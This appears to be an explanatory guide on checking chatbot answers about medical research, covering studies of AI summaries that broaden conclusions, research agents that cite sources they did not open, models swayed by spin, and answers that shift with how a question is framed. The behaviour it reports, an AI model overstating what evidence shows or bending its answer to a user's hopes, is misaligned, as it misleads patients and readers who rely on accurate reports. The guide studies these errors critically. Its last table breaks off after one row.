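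A single summary can drop several details at once. The original authors concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks. They specified two weekly doses, described the young patients' other treatments, and noted that the drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. That omits the comparison, the doses and the duration, and adds a claim about safety that the authors' conclusion doesn't contain.

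The researchers tried three prompts. In the simple prompt, they only asked the model for a summary. In the systematic prompt, they told it to take a deep breath and work step by step, and in the accuracy prompt, they told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table gives the number of texts with a broad conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of the original abstracts had one.

| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
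|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

The increase from 20 to 65 for ChatGPT-4o is a net figure, because the model broadened 48 conclusions and narrowed 3. Only 80 abstracts had a restricted conclusion to broaden, so ChatGPT-4o broadened 60% of those (48 ÷ 80). With the accuracy prompt, it broadened 61 of the 80, or 76%.

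Asking for accuracy therefore made most models worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, drawing 24 broad conclusions instead of 31. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the prompt might work like an instruction not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this, and they tried only one wording of the prompt. Across all the models, the effect was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.020, where the study's threshold was 0.025).

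For the four models tested on both sets of abstracts, nearly all the broadening happened in medicine. Of the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals, 88 already had a broad conclusion, which left little to broaden. With the simple prompt, 91 of the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo had a broad conclusion, compared with 88 by GPT-3.5 Turbo, 86 by Claude 2 and 83 by LLaMA 2. Leading medical journals usually report results in the past tense, so a summary in the present tense differs from the original more often in medicine. The rates for medical abstracts shouldn't be applied to other fields.

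The researchers also compared summaries of 100 full medical articles with those that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to have a broad conclusion. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were significantly more likely than the articles to have one, and their odds of having one were 4.85 times those of the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The comparison with experts is demanding because they were specialists writing for other specialists. University press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have done worse.

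In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models overgeneralise because they learn from texts in which experts do the same, for example by extending results from Western samples to all people. Raters may reinforce this by preferring answers that sound widely applicable. The study did not test either explanation.

### Why an odds ratio is not "times more likely"

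The abstract of the paper describes the odds ratio of 4.85 as summaries being "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations. This is a common mistake, and it overstates the result. The *odds* of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an *odds ratio* divides one group's odds by another's. A *risk ratio* divides the chances themselves, which is what most readers understand by "times as likely". For ChatGPT-4o with the simple prompt:

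- odds for the summaries: 65 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.86
- odds for the original abstracts: 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25
- odds ratio: 1.86 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 7.4
- risk ratio: 65% ÷ 20% = 3.25

A broad conclusion was 3.25 times as likely in the summaries, but the odds were more than seven times as high. The two ratios are nearly equal for rare events. If 2% of one group and 1% of another have some condition, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.02. The difference grows as the event becomes more common, and broad conclusions are very common.

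To convert an odds ratio (OR), a reader needs the share *p* of the comparison group in which the event occurred:

risk ratio = OR ÷ (1 − p + p × OR)

The same odds ratio of 4.85 can stand for quite different risk ratios.

| Expert summaries with a broad conclusion | Model summaries with one | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.1 |
| 20% | 55% | 2.7 |
| 40% | 76% | 1.9 |

These conversions are approximate, because the researchers' statistical model also allowed for differences between articles.

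The same wording elsewhere in the paper leads to impossible results. Peters and Chin-Yee write that summaries from all models combined were twice as likely as the abstracts to have a broad conclusion. But 54% of the 200 abstracts had one, and twice that is 108%. They also write that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times as likely to have one, but 20% of the medical abstracts did, so no model could exceed five times that rate.

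Their result for *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, needs the same correction. They report that broad conclusions were 76% less likely at temperature 0 than at 0.7, but the odds fell by 76%, not the probability. If 65% of summaries had a broad conclusion at 0.7, the odds would drop from 1.86 to about 0.45, which means about 31% of summaries would have one at 0. The share would fall by roughly half, which is still a large improvement.

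A reviewer who finds "times more likely" in an answer should check whether the source reports an odds ratio. If it does, wording such as "the odds were nearly five times as high" is a safe correction.

### What a broad conclusion does and doesn't prove

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how far summaries departed from their sources, not whether the broader claims were false. They accept that some generic statements are justified. For example, "Statins reduce the risk of major cardiovascular events" is generic and in the present tense, and many trials support it. If a summary of a single trial made this claim, it would be unfaithful to that trial but accurate.

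Some of the shifts they counted are also slight. One abstract reported that, among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated with" fewer cancers and cancer deaths than no surgery. DeepSeek kept the population and the comparison but wrote "is associated with", and a doctor would probably take the two sentences to mean the same thing. A hedged sentence such as "X may lower blood pressure" would also have counted as a broad conclusion.

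Shifts from a description to a recommendation, the most consequential kind, were rare in the four older models, for which the paper gives a breakdown. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's 200 summaries of abstracts contained 51 shifts to a generic statement and 41 to the present tense, but only 5 from a description to a recommendation. In 7 others it turned a recommendation into a description. All four models removed more recommendations than they added, 30 against 19 in total. So these models, at least, broadened findings mainly by changing the grammar.

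Matt Grawitch's blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science* calls the study careful but advises caution about its conclusions, and notes that the study defines overgeneralisation very specifically. This definition makes the coding reliable, but a summary with one present-tense verb counts the same as one that recommends an unsafe treatment. The percentages therefore measure how often wording broadened rather than how often a reader would come to harm.

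### How readers and models interpret generic statements

Whether a change of tense matters depends partly on how people read it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 lay readers (people with at most an undergraduate degree) and 240 experts (mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers) to rate 18 research conclusions. They also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The five-point scales covered how broadly each conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely the rater was to read more about it, share it or use it. Each conclusion was generic ("statins reduce…"), in the past tense, or hedged with "might" or "the study suggests".

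The table shows how ratings of the generic versions differed from those of lay readers, in points on the five-point scale.

| Group | Applies broadly | Credible | Likely to use or share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

A researcher who writes "X lowers blood pressure in older people" may mean something narrower than a patient will understand. The study's researchers had expected lay readers to give the highest ratings, but both models gave higher ones.

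At the end of the survey, participants chose the best wording for a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the people who made a choice, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% preferred the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its responses. One reason it gave was that hedging could dilute the message. DeepSeek chose the generic in only 4%, even though it had rated generic statements as applying more broadly than any other group had. A model's ratings are therefore a weak guide to how it will phrase a finding.

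Putting a finding in the past tense lowered ratings of how broadly it applied by an average of 0.36 points across all groups and slightly raised its credibility. But Peters and colleagues point out that lay readers still took past-tense findings to apply far more widely than the psychologists and biomedical researchers did. "Lowered" is more faithful than "lowers", but the past tense alone doesn't show that the trial included no one over 80, so the sentence also has to state the ages.

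The participants saw single sentences without the article around them, all from two fields, and nobody measured what they already knew about each topic.

### Evidence from newer models

The newest models in the 2025 study date from early that year. Nobody appears to have published a replication on 2026 models, so we don't know how current chatbots would score on the same abstracts. Two studies from 2026 measure related errors.

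Hedges can disappear even when a model only has to reword a sentence. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from research papers and radiology reports. In one sentence, the radiologist gave COPD, a lung disease, as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small model, paraphrased this as space caused by COPD.

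Paraphrasing changed how certain 37.5% to 64.0% of the scientific sentences sounded, depending on the model. Rewriting them as if for *The New York Times* changed up to 75.3%. For radiology sentences, the rates for paraphrases and patient-friendly versions ranged from 12.5% to 38.3%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In radiology, repeated paraphrasing raised certainty in more sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it in 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An answer that summarises another summary therefore deserves extra suspicion.

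A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, made these judgements. In a check on 240 pairs of texts, it matched the average human view better than a typical individual did. But the 129 people in that check agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that many of the changes are small enough to dispute.

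Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested more capable systems on longer work. They use *smoothing* for a conclusion that some of the evidence supports but that is stronger or broader than all of it together warrants. Seven systems wrote research reports with references. For each main conclusion, one program searched the cited documents for support and another for anything that limited or contradicted it. A judging model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, with 3 or more meaning materially misleading. These are the results on the largest of four sets of questions:

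| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The researchers call the error in "older people" *scope expansion*, and it recurs. In another case, a report claimed that a type of image-recognition model needs substantially fewer parameters and is less prone to overfitting (learning the training examples too closely to handle new ones). The cited papers showed advantages only in particular comparisons, and these models can be more prone to overfitting when data are scarce.

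The percentages are less exact than they look. In a sample of 73 claims, a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored 3 or more. The two human annotators gave the same score 58% of the time, though their scores were rarely more than one point apart.

Singha Roy and colleagues also overstate a finding themselves when they describe the 2025 study. They write that LLM summaries "are nearly five times more likely than human-written ones to overgeneralize". Checking this against the list of details shows that they generalize from the three models in that comparison to all language models, and from experts writing for one medical digest to all human writers. They also treat the odds ratio as a likelihood, but that mistake was already in the original abstract.

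### Which remedies have evidence

The best-supported remedy is to give the model the full text of the sources and instructions to match its claims to the evidence. Systems with web search often cite documents without opening them. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, so they worked mostly from search excerpts, which may not include the limits of a finding. Singha Roy and colleagues had both models rewrite their reports under different conditions and measured the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more.

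| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| Web search and instructions | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| Full documents | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12.1% | 25.1% |

Each change helped a little by itself, and the two together removed more than half of the smoothed conclusions. The new reports were 30% to 40% longer, so the improvement didn't come from writing less. Some of the gain may have come from instructions that matched the judge's scoring criteria, but the approach takes a user little effort. For drug X, a user would upload the article and ask the chatbot to state who took part, how large the effect was and how long the trial lasted, to use the past tense, and to keep every "may" and "suggests". Nobody has tested this exact wording.

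Specific instructions probably work better than a general request for accuracy, which backfired in most of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. The instruction "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't specify which details to keep. Belem and colleagues found that prompts could reduce changes in certainty but not eliminate them.

The evidence on temperature is conflicting. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to 0 for important work. But Belem and colleagues found that *greedy decoding*, in which a model always picks the most likely next word, as it does at temperature 0, consistently changed certainty more often, mostly by increasing it. Peters and Chin-Yee counted grammatical forms in summaries, while Belem and colleagues compared the certainty of single sentences, so the results could both be right. Many chat websites don't let users change the temperature.

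Choosing a model by its past results is also unreliable. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude because its summaries stayed closest to the originals in 2025. In the 2026 reports, both Claude models smoothed about twice as many conclusions as the two GPT-5.6 models. The tasks were different, but a recommendation that is a year and several versions old isn't enough reason to choose a model.

Asking for quotations makes an answer faster to check, but the quotations may not support the whole claim. *Verifiable by Construction* tested 14 models on 222 questions about clinical guidelines, with instructions to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The best of the 14 models, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3%. Searching the same guideline sections for better quotations raised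 Claude's figure to 85.1%, so most of its shortfall came from choosing quotations that were too short or incomplete. If a detail is missing from the quotation, a reviewer should therefore read the surrounding section before marking the claim as overstated. In the drug X answer, a quotation that ended at "blood pressure fell 4 mmHg more on X than on placebo" would be genuine, but it wouldn't show who took part.

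## Checking claims of cause and effect

In the constructed answer, "It also prevents strokes" follows the sentence about the drug X trial, so a reader will probably assume that the trial showed it. But according to the record, the trial showed only a fall in blood pressure. The stroke finding comes from a later follow-up, in which people were not randomly assigned to stay on X or stop. The answer's claim is an example of *causal overreach*, saying that one thing causes another when the evidence shows only that they occur together.

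To check such a claim, a reviewer should name the design of the study first, then find the strongest verb that the design supports.

### What each kind of study can show

In a *randomised trial*, researchers use chance to decide who gets a treatment, so the groups start out alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. If one group then does better by more than luck would explain, the treatment is the likely reason. The record contrasts the drug X trial with a "non-randomised" follow-up, so the trial was presumably randomised. A reviewer would confirm this in the methods section. If it was, "X lowered blood pressure" is a fair claim, but the trial justifies such causal claims only for the outcomes it measured.

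In an *observational study*, researchers record what happens without assigning the treatment. Such a study can show that two things occur together, but there may be several reasons why. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a correlation between wine and a disease. Wine might cause the disease, the disease might lead people to drink more wine, or wine drinkers might share some other habit that raises their risk. Similarly, if patients taking X have fewer strokes, X might prevent strokes, patients might stop taking X after a stroke, or those who stayed on X might have been healthier to begin with.

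A *before-and-after comparison* measures the same people or group twice, with some change in between. It can show a difference but not its cause. Blood pressure varies from day to day, and people tend to join a trial when theirs is high, so many will have a lower reading later whatever they take. Suppose blood pressure fell by 10 mmHg on drug X and by 6 mmHg on placebo. Someone who looked only at the drug group would credit the drug with the full 10 mmHg, although the difference from placebo is only 4 mmHg.

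*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* compares press releases from before and after a widely publicised paper on such overstatements. The share that overstated correlational findings fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, but the researchers warn that other factors or natural fluctuation may explain the drop. "Following" is a good word for the title because it gives only the order of events.

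### How a third factor can produce an association

Suppose the follow-up of drug X covered 2,000 patients, half fit and half frail. Frail patients have more strokes and are more likely to stop taking their tablets. X itself has no effect on strokes.

| | Stayed on X | Strokes | Stopped X | Strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 800 | 16 (2%) | 200 | 4 (2%) |
| Frail | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
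| All | 1,000 | 36 (3.6%) | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) |

Overall, the patients who stayed on X had 57% fewer strokes. But among fit patients, the risk was the same whether they stayed on X or not, and the same was true among frail patients. The whole difference arose because most of those who stayed were fit.

If the researchers had chosen at random who continued, each group would have contained about 500 fit and 500 frail patients. Each group would then have had about 60 strokes (10 among the fit patients and 50 among the frail), or 6%, and the apparent benefit would have disappeared.

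Researchers can also remove the effect by comparing fit patients with fit patients and frail with frail, as in the table. Observational studies often adjust this way, but only for factors that somebody recorded. If nobody recorded who was frail, the researchers would see only the bottom row.

X may well prevent some strokes, since high blood pressure is a known cause of stroke. But the follow-up can't establish whether it does, so "It also prevents strokes" is too certain.

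### A ladder of wording

Sumner and colleagues rated claims on a seven-point scale. The table below shows the five steps that assert a relationship, using drug X as an example. The right column is a rule of thumb and not part of their study.

| Step | Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlational | "Taking X is associated with fewer strokes" | An observational study |
| Ambiguous | "Taking X is linked to fewer strokes" | The same, though some readers will take it as causal |
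| Conditional causal | "X may reduce strokes" | An observational study and a good reason to suspect a cause, or an inconclusive trial |
| Can cause | "X can reduce strokes" | A randomised trial that found fewer strokes |
| Unconditionally causal | "X reduces strokes", "X prevents strokes" | Randomised trials that found fewer strokes in the people the sentence covers |

Hedged causal wording, in the middle of the ladder, is of limited use to readers. In *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?*, Wang and Yu (2026) put "may" and "might" in the same class as "associated with", because earlier research found that general readers often struggle to tell them apart. They class "can" with the causal verbs.

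Readers can infer cause even from the weakest wording. *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* (Gershman and Ullman, 2023) reports experiments in which participants took "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" to mean that X causes Y. Replacing "prevents" with "is associated with" would make the answer accurate but might not change what a patient believes. It is safer to describe what happened to the patients who stayed on X and add that this does not establish that X was the reason.

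#### Verbs that hide a cause

Many causal claims use verbs that imply cause, such as "boosts", "protects", "cuts", "drives" and "helps", rather than the word "cause" itself. A reviewer can test a sentence by asking whether it would still be true if X had no effect on strokes. In the table above, "Patients who stayed on X had fewer strokes" would still be true, but "X protects against strokes" would be false, so it is a causal claim.

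The test also works for nouns and advice. "Take X to lower your risk of stroke" makes sense only if X has an effect. "Risk factor" is harder to classify, because some authors use it for anything that predicts a disease and others for a cause. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of 66 medical articles, found the term in 59 of them, and some authors implied that risk factors were causes by discussing them as targets for treatment.

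Verbs can also imply unproven causal claims in research on the inner workings of AI models. Researchers often write that a model "encodes" information when they have shown only that a program can extract it from the model's internal signals. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examined 185 claims from this research and judged that readers could take 53.5% of them as more causal than the method justified.

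An explanation can suggest a cause too. "Patients who stayed on X had fewer strokes, because lower pressure puts less strain on the arteries" contains a true observation and a reasonable mechanism, but "because" turns them into a causal claim. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* raises the concern that researchers who explain a correlation unintentionally lead readers to conclude that it is causal. If an answer offers a mechanism, the reviewer should check whether the source tested it.

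### From the paper to the news

Papers themselves often overstate cause and effect. Wang and Yu studied 91,933 abstracts of observational studies whose conclusions claimed either an association or a cause. A language model trained for the task classified 31.7% of those conclusions as causal. An earlier team read 525 papers on obesity and nutrition by hand and reported almost the same share, 31%. After adjusting for topic, study design and journal, Wang and Yu found that causal claims were more common among smaller teams and authors who had published fewer observational studies.

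Not all of these claims are errors. Researchers disagree about when observational data justify causal language, and the classifier checked only the wording, not the evidence. Some journals have rules on this. JAMA allows causal language only for randomised trials, according to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* found that the wording in the AI papers it examined overstated causation about as often in the body (52.9%) as in the abstract (53.3%). A reviewer therefore can't rely on a paper's wording, even in the body, and has to check the study's design.

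Sumner and colleagues collected 462 health-related press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers they described and 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated only if it went beyond the paper, so they didn't count overreach in the paper itself.

| Exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release didn't |
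|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlational research | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The figures for causal claims in press releases are a useful human baseline for chatbots. About one release in three made a correlational finding sound more causal than the paper did, even though the writers were professionals with access to the scientists. News outlets covered 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

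News stories exaggerated a causal claim 81% of the time when the press release had done so and 18% of the time when it had not, making exaggeration 4.5 times as likely. The paper also gives an odds ratio of 20.

The study is observational, so it can't show that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A scientist who overstated a finding to the press office might also have overstated it to journalists. A later randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, tested the effect of press releases more directly by suggesting changes to their wording. The researchers counted a headline as correct if it made a strong claim about an experiment or a cautious one about a correlation. When they suggested changes to the press release headline, 56% of news headlines were correct, compared with 52% when they didn't. The improvement was small, partly because the comparison included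 press releases whose writers had rejected the suggestions.

An answer based on a press release or news story can be faithful to its source and still overstate the research. The reviewer should trace the claim back to the paper before choosing a verb such as "causes" or "is linked to".

### Spin

Randomised trials can also lead to overreach if their authors make a disappointing result sound favourable, which researchers call *spin*. Typically, the treatment made no significant difference to the trial's main outcome, and the abstract draws attention to something else. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis that found spin in about 60% of the abstracts of such trials.

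One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for advanced breast cancer that found no significant difference in its main outcome, the time until the cancer progressed (*p* = 0.43). The abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as treatment B, with results slightly favouring A. Researchers who rewrote the abstract without spin concluded that A "was not more effective". Their wording is safer because a non-significant result doesn't establish that two treatments are equal. The trial's confidence interval ran from a 26% lower rate of progression on A to a 14% higher one.

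Yun and colleagues gave 22 models 30 cancer abstracts with spin and the same 30 rewritten without it, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated the versions with spin 3.38 points higher. Clinicians and researchers who rated the same abstracts in an earlier study rated the versions with spin only 0.71 points higher.

The models could often recognise spin when asked. They classified 67% of the abstracts correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. But even the models that recognised spin well rated the treatments much more favourably when the abstract contained it.

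Spin also carried over into simplified summaries. The 22 models rewrote the abstracts for a reader aged about ten, and three models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. They gave scores 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. No human readers rated the summaries, so the effect on patients is unknown.

The rewritten abstracts sometimes differed in the results they reported as well as in wording. The breast cancer one, for example, added the death rates. The 3.38-point gap therefore reflects more than tone, though the experts reacted much less to the same texts. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

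Asking a model to look for spin before rating the treatment reduced the gap from 3.38 points to 1.14. It helped less in a second set of 150 abstracts from other areas of medicine, where GPT-4o had written the versions without spin. A user can easily add this step to a prompt, but it doesn't work well enough for a reviewer to depend on. A more reliable check is to find the main outcome in the methods section, read its result, and compare that result with the conclusion.

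### Overreach that models add

An answer *inherits* overreach if its source already makes the causal claim, and *adds* it if the source's wording is more cautious. A reviewer can correct added overreach by restoring the source's wording, but has to use the study design to correct inherited overreach.

Direct tests of whether the newest models present correlations as causes are hard to find. Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) tested three older models in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* They gave each model 1,000 abstracts about meaningless correlations, such as one between air quality in a Hawaiian town and searches for avocado toast, and asked for a news headline for each. Human annotators classified the headlines.

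When prompted to write as a journalist, GPT-4o mini claimed cause and effect in 35.4% of its headlines, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 28.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 17.5%. These figures include headlines with "might". For comparison, Carro and colleagues cite a rate of 22% for press releases written by people. Headlines are prone to exaggeration, so the same models might be more careful in an ordinary answer.

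When an abstract used causal wording, 71.7% of Claude's headlines stayed correlational, compared with 84.1% when it didn't. So Claude repeated some overreach from the abstracts, but it also added some, since up to 16% of its headlines were causal even when the abstract had no causal wording (a few of these may have made no claim at all). GPT-4o mini was less affected by the abstract's wording. It wrote slightly more causal headlines when the abstract stated that correlation does not imply causation than when the abstract used causal wording.

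In another test, Carro and colleagues gave the models lists of patients who had or hadn't taken a medicine and had or hadn't recovered. They designed the lists so that the medicine made no difference, then asked the models to rate its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right answer was 0, but GPT-4o mini never gave it, and its answers averaged 75. Claude's averaged 43 and Gemini's 34.

A newer paper, *Verifiable by Construction*, checked clinical answers from 14 models, most of them current, for claims that turned an association into a cause. It found 12 among 7,049 claims with genuine quotations, compared with 293 cases where the answer made a recommendation stronger than the quotation did. Turning an association into a cause was less likely here because the sources were clinical guidelines, which mostly give recommendations, so the models had few bare associations to exaggerate. The rate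 could be much higher for answers based on single observational studies.

Other recent tests cover only part of the problem. Peters and Chin-Yee counted changes of quantity, tense and recommendation, so their rates don't measure how often "associated with" becomes "causes". In Belem and colleagues' study, a small model turned a possible explanation into a cause while rewording a single sentence of the radiology report, but this doesn't show how often larger models make the same error.

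Software can find some possible errors for a person to check. *meta-pipe* (2026), a system that uses AI agents to write systematic reviews, scans its own drafts for 12 kinds of overclaiming. One is using verbs such as "caused" and "led to" when the data aren't randomised. Another is drawing conclusions about outcomes that the studies didn't measure. "It also prevents strokes" would be an example of the first, and also of the second if the answer cited only the trial.

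### How the question changes the conclusion

A patient who hopes that a drug works may ask about it differently from one who fears it doesn't. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences in wording change a model's answer when the evidence stays the same. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, abstracts of randomised trials along with pairs of opposite questions, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model labelled each answer by whether the outcome was higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment. The dataset had 6,614 pairs of questions.

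Answers to opposite questions led to the same label 72.0% of the time. When the researchers asked the same positive question twice, the labels matched only 76.2% of the time, because models vary from one attempt to the next. So of every 100 pairs of answers to opposite questions, 28 disagreed, and about 24 would have disagreed even if the phrasing had been the same.

Phrasing mattered more in longer conversations, where the user asked how effective the treatment was, mentioned a friend's good or bad experience, and pressed for confirmation ("that's safe right?"). Answers agreed 70.7% of the time when the framings were opposite and 78.4% when the framing was repeated. The gap was almost 8 points, compared with 3 for single questions. Using plain language instead of technical terms made no difference.

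A model assigned the labels, so some mismatches may be labeling errors. A mismatch can also be mild, such as "lower" versus "uncertain". The experiment also fixed the evidence in advance, whereas in ordinary use a chatbot searches for its own sources. Liu and colleagues found that even the role a user claims to have affects which studies a chatbot cites.

A neutral question, such as "What have randomised trials found about drug X and strokes?", avoids suggesting an answer and specifies the relevant study design. For an important decision, the user can also ask again in a new conversation. If the conclusion changes, they should read the studies instead of choosing the answer they prefer. Even if it stays the same, the chatbot may have repeated a mistake.

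### Too little cause

A reviewer who has learned to distrust causal verbs may start removing them even where the evidence supports them. If a randomised trial found that X lowered blood pressure, "taking X was associated with lower blood pressure" is true but understates the result, and could make a patient doubt a drug that works. *Claims of causality in health news* also counts a cautious headline about an experiment as a mismatch. Neither Carro and colleagues nor *Verifiable by Construction* counted such cases, so their results don't show how often models understate causal evidence.

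A causal claim can be correct without a randomised trial behind it. No trial has randomly assigned people to decades of smoking, yet "smoking causes lung cancer" is correct, because many kinds of evidence agree and researchers have ruled out the main alternatives. "Smoking is associated with lung cancer" would mislead by making a settled question sound open. The limit on observational studies applies to what a single study can show alone, so a reviewer should check whether the answer relies on one study or on a body of research.

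Treating missing evidence as evidence of no effect is also a mistake. *meta-pipe* flags the sentence "No difference in mortality was found" when it rests on two trials with 200 patients in total, because trials that small could easily miss a real difference. If a chatbot corrected "It also prevents strokes" to "X does not prevent strokes", it would make another claim that the follow-up can't support.

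## Checking claims that experts agree

The next sentence of the constructed answer, "Experts recommend it as the first treatment", is a claim about experts' opinions, so no trial of drug X can confirm it. It is an example of *false consensus*, which means presenting a view as generally agreed when only some of the relevant experts or bodies hold it. A complete claim of agreement has four parts.

| Part | Question for the reviewer | Record on drug X |
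|---|---|---|
| People | Whose opinions did someone count? | Those of three guideline panels |
| Question | What exactly did they agree on? | That X should be the first treatment to try |
| Date | When did they hold this opinion? | Not given |
| Dissent | How many did not share it? | Two panels |

The answer gives only the second part. The wording "One of three guideline panels recommends it as the first treatment" adds who the experts are and shows that they disagree. A reviewer who opened the guidelines could also add the panels' names and dates.

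The record doesn't show why the other two panels didn't rank X first. They may prefer another drug, list X among several equal options, or have finished their work before the trial. Writing "two of three panels reject X" would therefore introduce a new error.

### What counts as evidence of agreement

The table ranks the usual kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. The survey in the last row is made up.

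| Evidence | What it can show | Wording it supports |
|---|---|---|
| One paper | The opinion of its authors | "The researchers who ran the trial recommend X first" |
| Several papers | That more than one team holds the opinion | "Several research teams recommend X first" |
| One guideline | The position of one body | "One guideline panel recommends X first" |
| Several guidelines compared | How many bodies hold the position, and what the others recommend | "One of three guideline panels recommends X first" |
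| A survey of the field | The share of experts who hold the opinion, among those who replied | "In a 2026 survey, 40% of 500 heart specialists recommended X first" |

This ranking covers only evidence of whether experts agree. A good trial is better evidence that X works than a survey of doctors' opinions, but it can't show what doctors think.

Several papers count as several opinions only if different people wrote them. Five articles by one team are still one team's opinion.

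Comparing guidelines gives a count of bodies, which can differ greatly from the share of experts. Suppose that each of the three panels has 15 members and decides by simple majority, and that only one panel recommends X first:

- fewest possible supporters: 8 + 0 + 0 = 8 of 45 (18%)
- most possible supporters: 15 + 7 + 7 = 29 of 45 (64%)

"A third of experts recommend X first" could therefore be too high or too low.

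A survey counts people, but many of them may not answer. If 200 of 1,000 specialists reply and 160 of those favour X, the result is 80%. The share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 16% to 96%, depending on what the other 800 think.

### When should breast screening start?

Official bodies differ on when women should start having mammograms, X-rays that can show breast cancer before it causes symptoms. In a July Associated Press report, *When should you get a mammogram?*, Neergaard (2026) says this makes the decision confusing.

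The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024) recommends screening for all women "every other year starting at age 40 and continuing through age 74". Under the American Cancer Society's advice, last revised in July 2026, women at average risk "have the option to start screening" at 40 to 44 and "should get mammograms every year" at 45 to 54. From 55, they can choose between every year and every other year.

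Britain's National Health Service (NHS) starts breast screening later. According to its *Who breast screening is for*, last reviewed in October 2025, it offers screening to women "aged 50 up to your 71st birthday". It sends the first invitation when they are between 50 and 53.

Two more American bodies disagreed publicly about breast cancer screening in April 2026. The American College of Physicians' *New guidance from ACP* (2026) recommends that women at average risk be screened every two years from 50 to 74 and discuss screening with a doctor before 50. The American College of Radiology replied the same day in *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines Are a Step Backward* (2026) that women should start yearly screening at 40.

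The last column of this table shows how many mammograms a healthy woman at average risk would have by age 74 under each schedule.

| Body | Starting age | Interval | Mammograms by 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS | 50 to 53 | Every 3 years, until 71 | 6 or 7 |
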